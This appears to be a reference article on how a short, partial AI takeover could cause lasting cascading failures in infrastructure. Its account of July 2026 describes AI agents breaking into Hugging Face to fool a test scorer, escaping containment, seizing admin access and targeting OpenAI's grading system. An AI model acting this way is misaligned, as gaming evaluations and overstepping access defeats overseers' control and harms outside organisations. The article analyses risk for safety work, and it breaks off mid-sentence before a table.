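# Cascading failures from a partial and temporary AI takeover of critical systems

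## What a contained AI takeover is and how failures cascade

An AI takeover occurs when an artificial intelligence system gains control over people's resources or institutions without authorisation. Most writing on the subject concerns a permanent takeover of all of society. In a partial seizure, an AI system gains unauthorised control of some computers, accounts, money or equipment, while people continue to run everything else. OpenAI's agents carried out a seizure of this kind in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A partial seizure is a contained episode if people end it, even if it leaves damage behind.

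Damage from an AI takeover may continue after the AI system loses control. Power grids, payment networks and ports support other services, some of which can fail hours or weeks after the original fault. An AI system that held a grid control room for an afternoon might leave hospitals running on generators the next day and a factory shut the next month. How long the damage continues depends largely on how failures spread, which engineers and sociologists have studied for decades, though not with AI in mind.

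### Power-seeking and permanent disempowerment

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seize anything is that money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly any objective, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire them even if nobody asked it to. Researchers call this behaviour power-seeking. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the risk in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power is good for, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway; (4) some deployed systems do seek power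 with high impact, which Carlsmith sets at more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars; (5) this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six premises being true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

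A contained episode falls between premises 4 and 5. It may reach the trillion-dollar mark, but it never leads directly to permanent disempowerment, because people have by definition taken back what the AI system held. One episode might leave a society less able to cope with the next, but permanent disempowerment by that route would take another seizure and need a separate argument. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar mark is a total across all the systems involved, so many modest incidents could reach it as easily as one enormous one.

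Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but has no aims and does not resist the people cleaning it, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against them. In a contained episode, responders face an active opponent while the AI system holds control, and passive damage afterward. Blackouts and market crashes are useful evidence about that damage, but a poorer guide to how an AI system would resist responders.

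A severe contained episode is also easier to argue for than extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even civilisation-scale harm is not existential if people survive, keep or recover their ability to run their affairs, and can rebuild enough to have a viable future. Arguing for a severe contained episode therefore means explaining only why recovery would be slow and incomplete, not why adaptation and recovery would all fail.

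### Degrees of loss of control

Policy documents use the broader term "loss of control", which has several meanings. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found it applied to a powerful system's sudden escape from a laboratory, dependence on AI that deepens over years, and failures of AI products already on sale. Official definitions also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would cover a contained episode. The International AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which might exclude such an episode.

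Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorted loss of control into three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to stop. Their examples are a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main case.

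The scheme classifies events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping the harmful process it has already started. To place scenarios on these axes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate economic loss, which they used as a proxy for both severity and persistence because worse disasters cost more, as do longer ones. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

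The bounded class starts at a loss of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues reached this figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. The assessment's threshold for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure was $100 million, so an AI system that damaged a grid could cause a national-level event under the government's definition that Apollo would classify as a deviation. The scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 at zero to $550 trillion at 100. The bounded class begins at about 62, and Carlsmith's trillion dollars is at about 81. The costliest events in the class are several hundred thousand times as expensive as the cheapest.

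A sizeable contained episode belongs in this middle class. One of the eight bounded scenarios, which Stix and colleagues take from Kalra and Boudreaux, closely matches such an episode. In it, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow drastically, people take the affected machines offline while the AI system resists, and recovery is slow. A small seizure that people easily undo is a deviation and has little to do with cascades.

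The method has weaknesses, some of which its designers acknowledge. They used the same dollar estimate on both axes, which puts every scenario on a single diagonal line. The graph therefore cannot show an event that is very costly but quickly stopped, which is the kind of event at issue here. Extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually simple to calculate. The scheme excludes human disempowerment, the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise, because its effects are too uncertain to price. Persistence covers only the interruption of harm, which Stix and colleagues compare to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. It leaves out recovery, which may take up most of the time in a contained episode.

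### Cascades, common-mode failures and interdependency

A cascade is a process in which one component's failure causes others to fail, which in turn cause more to fail. It can stay inside one system. A Canadian electricity definition in CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, describes an uncontrolled, successive loss of parts of the system after a triggering incident. A cascade can also cross between systems, when a disruption in one infrastructure knocks out a component of another and so disrupts that one as well. Infrastructures further along may then deliver less than usual "through no malfunction of their own", as Little puts it in *Controlling Cascading Failure*. For example, a water company may have working pumps but no electricity to run them.

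In a common-mode failure, many components fail together because they share a weakness, without one failure causing the next. Ten thousand computers with the same faulty program may all stop within a minute. Disconnecting them from one another will not help, whereas cutting the links in time can halt a cascade. Real events often combine both kinds of failure, as when a shared program fails on every computer and the systems that rely on those computers then fail too.

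Two systems are interdependent when each needs the other to work. People often use the word for one-way dependence too, and CIPedia's *Interdependency* notes that truly mutual dependence is rare. Lewis and Petit, in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, treat an interdependency as two one-way dependencies and advise studying each separately. They also distinguish first-order dependencies, where a supplier serves a user directly, from second-order ones, where it serves the user's supplier. A household has a first-order dependency on its electricity company and a second-order dependency, perhaps without knowing it, on the pipeline that feeds the power station. Mutual dependencies matter most during repair, because each system may need the other running before it can restart.

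*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the connections between infrastructures into four kinds. Lewis and Petit describe this classification as the most widely used in US homeland security. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly wrote the paper after the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite failed in 1998 and after a long power crisis in California.

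Two systems have a *physical* interdependency when each needs the other's material output. For example, a railway brings coal to a power station, which supplies the railway with electricity.

A system has a *cyber* interdependency when its state depends on information it receives through computers and communication lines. Grid operators use this technology to monitor and adjust distant equipment, and railway companies use it to track their wagons.

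A *geographic* interdependency comes from closeness alone. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same road bridge, a fire there could cut the road, the power and the data link together, even though traffic on the bridge affects neither the line nor the cable. In the terms used above, this is a common-mode failure, not a cascade.

A *logical* interdependency is any connection that does not fit the other three types, and it usually works through human decisions. For example, when petrol gets cheap, more people drive on holiday and the motorways jam, even though no fuel depot or road has broken.

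Logical dependencies are the least studied of the four kinds. Petit and Lewis (2016) complain in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that the category has become a catch-all for "human factors" that analysts rarely build into their assessments. This gap matters here because an AI system that seizes computers enters through cyber connections, but the disruption can spread through any of the four. If operators elsewhere disconnect their own equipment as a precaution, or customers rush to withdraw money from a bank that nobody has attacked, the damage has spread through decisions alone, and a map of pipes and cables would not have been enough to predict it.

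### Complex and tightly coupled systems

A map of connections also doesn't show how quickly failures spread along them. The best-known account of that comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half the core melted. Perrow credits a newcomer's insight, about two hours in, with saving the rest.

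Two properties make a system prone to accidents like this. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is so little slack or delay between parts that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, everyone understands what is happening but nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone else takes the class and the disruption doesn't spread. PSNet's review of *Normal Accidents*, on a US patient-safety website, suggests that many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Perrow lists nuclear plants, air transport,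 and banking and finance among the systems with both properties.

Tight coupling limits what rescuers can do. In a loosely coupled system, they can often improvise by delaying a step or finding a substitute. In a tightly coupled one, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, and the only buffers are those that designers built in beforehand. A buffer is a stock or backup, such as a battery, an inventory or a cash reserve, that keeps a system working for a time after its supply stops. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, and found no good way to resolve it. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, where people can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by the operators on the spot, who have the best chance of working out what has gone wrong.

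Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, though rare, and that society should abandon or redesign the most dangerous ones. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept much of his diagnosis but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and was right that extra safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also simplify systems and loosen the coupling between their parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors with strictly limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

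Perrow himself argues that most serious failures don't become catastrophes, because several conditions have to coincide. Hundreds of chemical plants could have had a disaster like the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but only Bhopal did. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same potential, and each lacked a necessary condition, such as an unfavorable wind or a nearby population. This argument assumes that the conditions coincide by chance, which is less safe to assume when an AI is choosing where and when to act.

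### Three durations

A contained episode has three durations: how long the AI system holds control, how long people go without a service, and how long the damage lasts. Suppose an AI system holds a regional electricity company's control computers for three hours before engineers cut it off. Restoring supply to every customer takes two days. During the outage, the molten metal in an aluminium smelter solidifies, and the plant needs six months to reopen. The outage lasts 16 times as long as the AI system's control, and the damage to the smelter lasts nearly 1,500 times as long. The damage is permanent if the smelter never reopens.

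The periods being measured need not start together. An AI system might sit unnoticed in a network for weeks before anything fails, which would make the damage look brief by comparison even though it was no smaller. Stix and colleagues also warn that it may be hard to say when control was lost. A single ratio of durations can therefore mislead, and it is safer to give each duration separately.

### The steps of the argument

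Five things must happen for a short seizure to cause long damage. An AI system must take control of an important system (seizure). The disruption must spread to services the AI system never controlled (propagation). People must fail to stop that spread in time (failed containment), which can happen even if they shut the AI system out promptly, because removing the cause of a cascade does not stop it once it is under way. Restoring services must take much longer than the seizure lasted (slow restoration). Finally, some of the harm must remain after services are running again (lasting loss).

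Each step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki, who describe a similar sequence of failures that continues to extinction, insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can seize computers, but not whether a grid would fail if they seized its controls. Failures can spread across a region in seconds, as a blackout with a mundane technical cause shows, but that isn't evidence that an AI system could start one. A sequence can also be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely. If each of the five steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would occur about 3% of the time.

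That calculation oversimplifies by treating the steps as a single sequence. Some steps may happen at the same time, and several routes may lead to the same loss. If the other routes share the weaknesses of the one that is blocked, blocking it lowers the risk by less than it seems to. The steps also vary in degree. A cascade may stop after two systems or ten, and a service may be partly restored within an hour but not fully restored for a month.

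## What AI systems have taken control of, and what they could hold

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents taking control of other people's computers. An agent is a copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. To test how well its models could break into software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

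Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs events from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

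### The break-in at Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards. The attackers divided up the work on the message board, where one agent that played only a minor part in the attack itself sent about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active.

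On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face users exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. By early the next morning agents were reading files on Hugging Face's servers, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and had full control of at least one underlying machine. They also held keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

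According to Hugging Face's records, the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside the company's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they took about 17,600 actions in all.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass a test. Many ExploitGym exercises are impossible to solve as intended, though its designers did not mean them to be. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any exercise. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check their method, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so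 that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

Most of the attack ended at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 of the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but could not establish which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The agents that Wijk and colleagues quote from that day did little to resist. One considered making itself a new key but decided to wait, and another told the message board that the route no longer worked.

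OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. It found out a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because its attacker had used them. The incident therefore counts as contained, but Hugging Face stopped what remained of the attack while OpenAI was still unaware of it.

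Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at activity from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and any attacks on other targets. Their roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that the agents had faked, apparently as small tests.

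The transcripts were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes, often adopted the agents' viewpoint, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing. These problems cast more doubt on the account of the agents' motives and teamwork than on the basic facts of the break-in, which both companies have confirmed.

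### The episode of 19 July

Agents also took control of OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, a group of agents got out of the software container meant to confine them, took over the machine it ran on, and moved on to other machines connected to it. The evidence for this comes from OpenAI alone, because it happened after the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

On the same day, in a separate test, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage. They used it to become administrators again, first of the software store and then of a research cluster. They reached keys to the services that hold OpenAI's cloud passwords and manage its accounts, and they opened connections that may have exposed part of the research system to the internet. Shepparton News' *OpenAI's network was hacked by its own rogue AI agents* reports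 that they were targeting the automated system that grades the models but failed to alter the records it reviews.

A security alert went off that day. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole cluster along with its database and storage, delayed the training of its most advanced models, and on 29 July was still finding and shutting down a version of the research model. The agents seem to have held the cluster for a day at most, but the disruption inside OpenAI lasted at least ten times as long, partly because the company chose to switch so much off. The first group of agents had also left keys in shared storage that could be used for a second seizure.

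### How serious the incident was

The two episodes show that AI agents can take coordinated, unauthorised control of computing resources at more than one organisation and hold them for days. They are strong evidence for seizure, the first of the five steps from a short seizure to lasting damage, but almost no evidence for the second, propagation. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or the availability of its products, and nobody has reported that a hospital, bank or utility lost a service. The agents were not trying to disrupt anything, and the machines they held did little urgent work for outsiders, since a researcher who cannot download a dataset can usually wait.

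Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after the investigation, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical known case was a single agent that edited a test to pass it. She thought July's events were more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with the AI company itself. She expected that within about six months agents could set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company. The July agents had made little effort to hide from people, and she saw no reason to count on that next time.

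Some readers gave it less weight. One replied that "rogue" might be the wrong word for a system that is just trying very hard to finish its task, since sending messages, hiding information and influencing the examiner can all help with that. Another listed ways AI might seize power over the whole world, such as robots or biological weapons, and doubted that most would be available within six months. A summary by Redwood Research partly supports the calmer reading, since it found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though the worst examples included a malicious code change with a misleading description.

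This disagreement matters a great deal for permanent takeover and much less for a contained episode. An agent that took over a hospital's servers to improve a test score would still leave the hospital without servers. Motive would affect how hard the agent was to remove, but the July evidence on that is thin. A large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face had already stopped before the company cut access, probably because something outside shut them down. Some of the rest waited or gave up when they lost access, while the agents inside OpenAI were still extending theirs on the day the alert went off.

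### Misuse, denial and exhaustion

A seizure can harm outsiders in three ways, and all three occurred on a small scale in July.

*Misuse* means the AI system does something harmful with a resource it holds. The agents took over a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. The harm from misuse depends on what the resource can reach and who trusts it. Removing the AI system prevents further misuse, but does not reverse a payment it has sent or repair a pump it has wrecked.

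*Denial* means that the usual users cannot access the resource. The AI system may lock them out or occupy a machine they need. Responders can also cause denial, as OpenAI did on 5 July when it took its software store offline after discovering that agents had administrator access to it. Denial often outlasts the AI system's control because the owners have to check or rebuild the resource before they can trust it again.

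*Exhaustion* means that the AI system uses so much of a shared resource that too little remains for others. The system doesn't need to control the resource. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the software store, which stopped working. No agent is known to have intended this. OpenAI cleaned up, then resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents soon rebuilt their message board by a different method.

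Exhaustion is usually the easiest of the three to reverse, because a shared service can recover once the excess demand stops. The July outage lasted longer because investigators also found a break-in, and OpenAI had to treat the store as compromised.

### What an AI system could hold

How soon outsiders would notice a seizure depends on the kind of resource and on which of the three routes the harm takes.

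The July agents mostly held *computing power*. An AI system that uses only spare capacity may go unnoticed by the owner for weeks, but if it displaces a machine's existing work, any website, booking system or payment service running there fails within seconds or minutes. Customers can often move their work to another data centre, unless many of them need to move at once. A few companies own most large cloud systems, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, points out that several large outages have already shown the danger of this concentration. Other services are also coming to depend on the computers that run AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to classify the AI sector as critical infrastructure and argues that one attack on it could cascade through several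 industries (SC Media, *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure*, 2026).

*Credentials* are the passwords and digital keys that open other systems. They are unusual because an AI system can copy one while the owner's copy keeps working, so nobody notices a loss. The 14 sets of login details that agents found on 10 July still worked for their owners. Outsiders tend to notice when the owner cancels a key, since every person and program that relied on it loses access at once. The owner can cancel a key in minutes but may need days to find everything that used it. Deciding whether to cancel is harder when a key gives wider access, because leaving it active helps the AI system more and cancelling it stops more legitimate work.

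An AI system can copy *stored data*, withhold it or change it. Copying, as when agents took private files from Hugging Face, invades privacy but stops no service. People notice withheld data quickly. Hospital staff who cannot open medication records find out within minutes and switch to paper, which is slower, and port staff who have lost their cargo lists cannot tell which container to release. Altered data takes the longest to discover, because a wrong entry in a stock list or a table of equipment settings has no effect until someone acts on it. By then the backups may contain it too. Once people know that some records are false, they have to check the others.

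*Money and trading authority* differ in how quickly their misuse affects others. Taking money from a company's account hurts its suppliers and staff only when their next payment falls due, which may be days away, and the company can draw on its other cash. Banks have less time because they count on incoming money to cover what they send out. If a large bank stops sending payments at noon, others can be short by evening. Trading authority, meaning permission to buy and sell on someone's behalf, has the fastest effects because markets respond to large orders in well under a second. Some firms already give AI agents this authority.

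*Control of equipment* covers switches, pumps, valves, cranes and refrigeration. The delay depends on physics and buffers. Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second, so losing a large generator affects the whole grid at once. Water towers keep taps running for some hours after the pumps stop. Chilled food also lasts a little while, which gives some protection against the kind of attacks criminals have made on supermarket refrigeration. Equipment is the only one of the five resources that an AI system can physically break, and getting a spare part may take far longer than issuing a new password.

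The July agents did not take control of any industrial equipment, so the evidence for this last kind of seizure is indirect. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, reports that attackers now use AI to find weaknesses in industrial controllers and compromise them faster. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, writes that government-backed groups are already mapping how industrial plants control their machinery. Both sources have an interest in the subject, since the first comes from an industry coalition and Lee runs a company that sells industrial security. People choose the targets in the cases they describe, so the cases show that the necessary skills exist, but not that an AI system would use them unprompted.

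### Advice and direct control in infrastructure today

A power company may already have installed an AI system, so the system might not have to break in. How much it could do from the inside depends on whether it advises people or operates equipment itself.

Pendleton and colleagues judge that AI is already becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. The specific uses named in other sources are mostly forecasting, monitoring and coordination. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* describes utilities using AI to predict demand and security teams using it to spot intruders. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions balancing the load on a grid and coordinating traffic. These uses are closer to control, but the AI could be either sending commands or making suggestions to a person who sends them.

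The newest models, which can write code and use other software, are coming into use in the same places. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such models in infrastructure, finds them increasingly common in energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance. They summarise what is happening in a system, generate code, operate other tools, and support or automate decisions. The survey looks for recurring kinds of failure and does not measure how common each use is. The companies themselves may not know, because employees sometimes use public AI tools to troubleshoot or write code without approval or any record.

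The consequences of losing AI vary just as widely. A grid company that lost its demand forecasts could fall back on older methods and keep more power stations in reserve, at some cost. If its intrusion detector failed, the power would stay on, but the grid would be easier to attack. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a faulty AI model at a bank, which might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, with a faulty AI-enabled control system at a utility, which could leave homes without electricity or water. The harm depends as much on the authority the company has given the system as on the industry. A bank that let a model approve payments by itself would be more exposed than a utility that used one to search its manuals.

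An AI system that only gives advice can still cause harm, even if it never operates a switch. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company that uses an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker corrupts one of the documents it consults, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that looks correct but is unsafe. A tired operator with little time accepts it. The action strains neighbouring parts of the grid, while other programs reuse the false information and slow down the diagnosis. An assistant pursuing its own aims could do the same without an attacker, but it would need a person to agree each time, and a second opinion could stop it.

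The remedy Thapa and colleagues call *bounded deployment* limits what an AI system may do, which other systems it can reach and how much harm it could cause. It requires human approval for important actions and a way to undo them. Such limits work only if the system cannot get around them, and OpenAI had also meant to confine its agents. They don't protect against an AI system that breaks in from outside, as the July agents did at Hugging Face. A utility that has never bought AI could therefore still be seized, though its staff would know how to run the plant without AI.

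Fewer people may have the skill to step in during a failure if, as Pendleton and colleagues expect, AI gradually replaces human workers. They also point out that AI itself depends on critical systems, because data centres need electricity, water and communications. If a grid relies on AI that runs in a data centre on the same grid, a blackout could shut down the tools its operators would use to restore power. Backup generators at the data centre would give the operators some time, as long as the communication lines between the data centre and the grid still worked.

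## The mathematics of cascades in connected networks

The break-ins of July 2026 caused outsiders little trouble, because hardly anything urgent depended on the machines the agents controlled. How far a disruption would spread from a more important system depends on the connections around it. Mathematicians and physicists study this by treating infrastructure as a network of *nodes*, such as power stations, computers or banks, joined by *links*. Their models leave out most of what an engineer would want to know about a particular grid or market. But each isolates one mechanism, which makes it easier to see when a cascade dies out and when it disables nearly the whole network.

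### Branching

The simplest model ignores the network's structure and assumes that each failure causes r further failures on average. One failure then leads to an average of r failures in the next round, r² in the round after that, and so on, for an average total of 1 + r + r² + r³ + …. If r is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − r). Raising r from 0.8 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, therefore quadruples the average total from five failures to 20, counting the initial one.

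At r = 1 the formula gives no finite answer. Each failure causes one more on average, and although every cascade eventually dies out, a few grow so large first that the average total is infinite. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) note in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* that in models of this kind, the frequency of cascades is inversely proportional to their size raised to the power 3/2. A cascade 100 times as large is therefore 1,000 times as rare, so enormous ones can still happen. When r exceeds 1, a cascade may continue until nothing is left to break or somebody intervenes.

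The value of r can change from day to day. A power grid has a low r when it has plenty of spare capacity and a higher one under heavy demand, so the same seizure could cause five failures in spring and 20 in a heatwave. An AI system that causes initial failures at ten nodes does about ten times as much damage as it would with one, as long as the cascades don't overlap. Overlap is uncommon in networks with few short loops, and Brummitt and colleagues found that real power grids are close enough to this structure for a branching calculation to match their simulations well.

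### Overloads and thresholds

The branching model takes r as given, while overload models explain where it comes from. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, assume every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of something, such as energy or data, along the shortest route between them. A node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so at α = 0.2 every node can carry 20% more than usual. When a node fails, its traffic takes other routes. Nodes on those routes may then exceed their capacity and fail, which diverts their traffic to still other nodes.

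Motter and Lai removed one node at a time from simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes. In networks where a few nodes have very many links, removing the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others when each node had 20% spare capacity. Removing a random node usually had almost no effect, because most nodes carry little traffic. Networks in which every node had exactly three links didn't cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. On a map of the western US power grid, removing one heavily loaded node left less than half of the network connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. The power grid result may not hold for real grids, because the model assumes that traffic takes the shortest route and electricity doesn't.

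*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, reports that overloads on networks laid out in space spread outward from the damage at a nearly constant speed, and that they spread faster when there is less spare capacity. Operators can shrink the cascade by switching off some lightly loaded nodes straight after the first failure. Some of the people who lose service in a contained takeover might therefore lose it because responders chose to cut them off.

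Failures can also spread without any traffic moving. In a model by the network scientist Duncan Watts, a node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If banks fail when a quarter of their borrowers default, a bank with four borrowers fails after one default, while a bank with twelve can survive two. *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains that Watts called a node *vulnerable* if one failed neighbour is enough to bring it down and *stable* if it takes more. Researchers have applied the model to financial contagion, according to *Control of cascading failures using protective measures*, and forced selling can work in a similar way.

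For a single failure to set off a large cascade in a sparse network, the threshold must be below 1/z, where z is the average number of neighbours. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* adds that if enough nodes fail at the start, a large cascade follows whatever the threshold. A long record of surviving single failures is therefore poor evidence that a network would survive losing many nodes at once. An AI system with a password that many nodes accept might be able to cause such a loss.

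Having more suppliers doesn't always make a node safer. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (Di Muro, Valdez and colleagues, 2017) compares nodes that rely on one supplier with nodes that have five. With five suppliers per node, the system withstands more damage than it would with one if each node needs only one or two of them to function, but less if each needs three or more. For example, a factory that buys the same part from five suppliers may keep running when one fails, but a factory that needs a different part from each would have to stop.

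### Two networks that depend on each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) examines what happens when two networks depend on each other. It gives the example of power stations that need computers to control them and computers that need the stations for electricity.

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Within each network, links join nodes at random, with an average of k links per node. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither partner works without the other. To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected part of its own network, on the assumption that small, isolated fragments cannot function.

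The cascade begins when some of A's nodes fail at random, leaving a share p. The failed nodes' partners in B fail too. Some of the remaining nodes in A are now cut off from its main part, so they fail and bring down their partners. These losses break up B in different places from A, because B's nodes are linked differently. The nodes cut off from B's main part then fail and bring down their partners in A, which breaks up A further. Failures pass back and forth until no more fragments break off.

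Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, showed that one can find the outcome without following each round. Let P be the share of all nodes in A that still work at the end, which is the same as the share in B. A node in A works if three things are true:

1. It survived the initial failures. The probability of this is p.
2. At least one of its links in A leads to a working node. It has k links on average and each leads to a working node with probability P, so it has kP such links on average. Because the links are random, the chance that it has none is exp(−kP), and the chance that it has at least one is 1 − exp(−kP).
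3. At least one of its partner's links in B leads to a working node. B's links are independent of A's, so the probability is again 1 − exp(−kP).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives P = p(1 − exp(−kP))². A node in a single network has no partner, so the third condition does not apply and P = p(1 − exp(−kP)).

The square makes the coupled pair fail suddenly rather than gradually. When P is very small, 1 − exp(−kP) is almost equal to kP. For the single network, the right-hand side of the equation is then about pkP, so a tiny working part can sustain itself as long as pk is greater than 1. As more nodes fail, P shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at p = 1/k. For the coupled pair, the right-hand side is about p(kP)², which is much smaller than P when P is tiny. A tiny working part therefore cannot sustain itself, and P drops suddenly to zero from a larger value. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate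 that the drop comes at p = 2.4554/k, when the working share is still 1.2564/k.

With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until about 75% of its nodes are gone. The coupled pair collapses at about 39%. Just before that point 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives the following shares:

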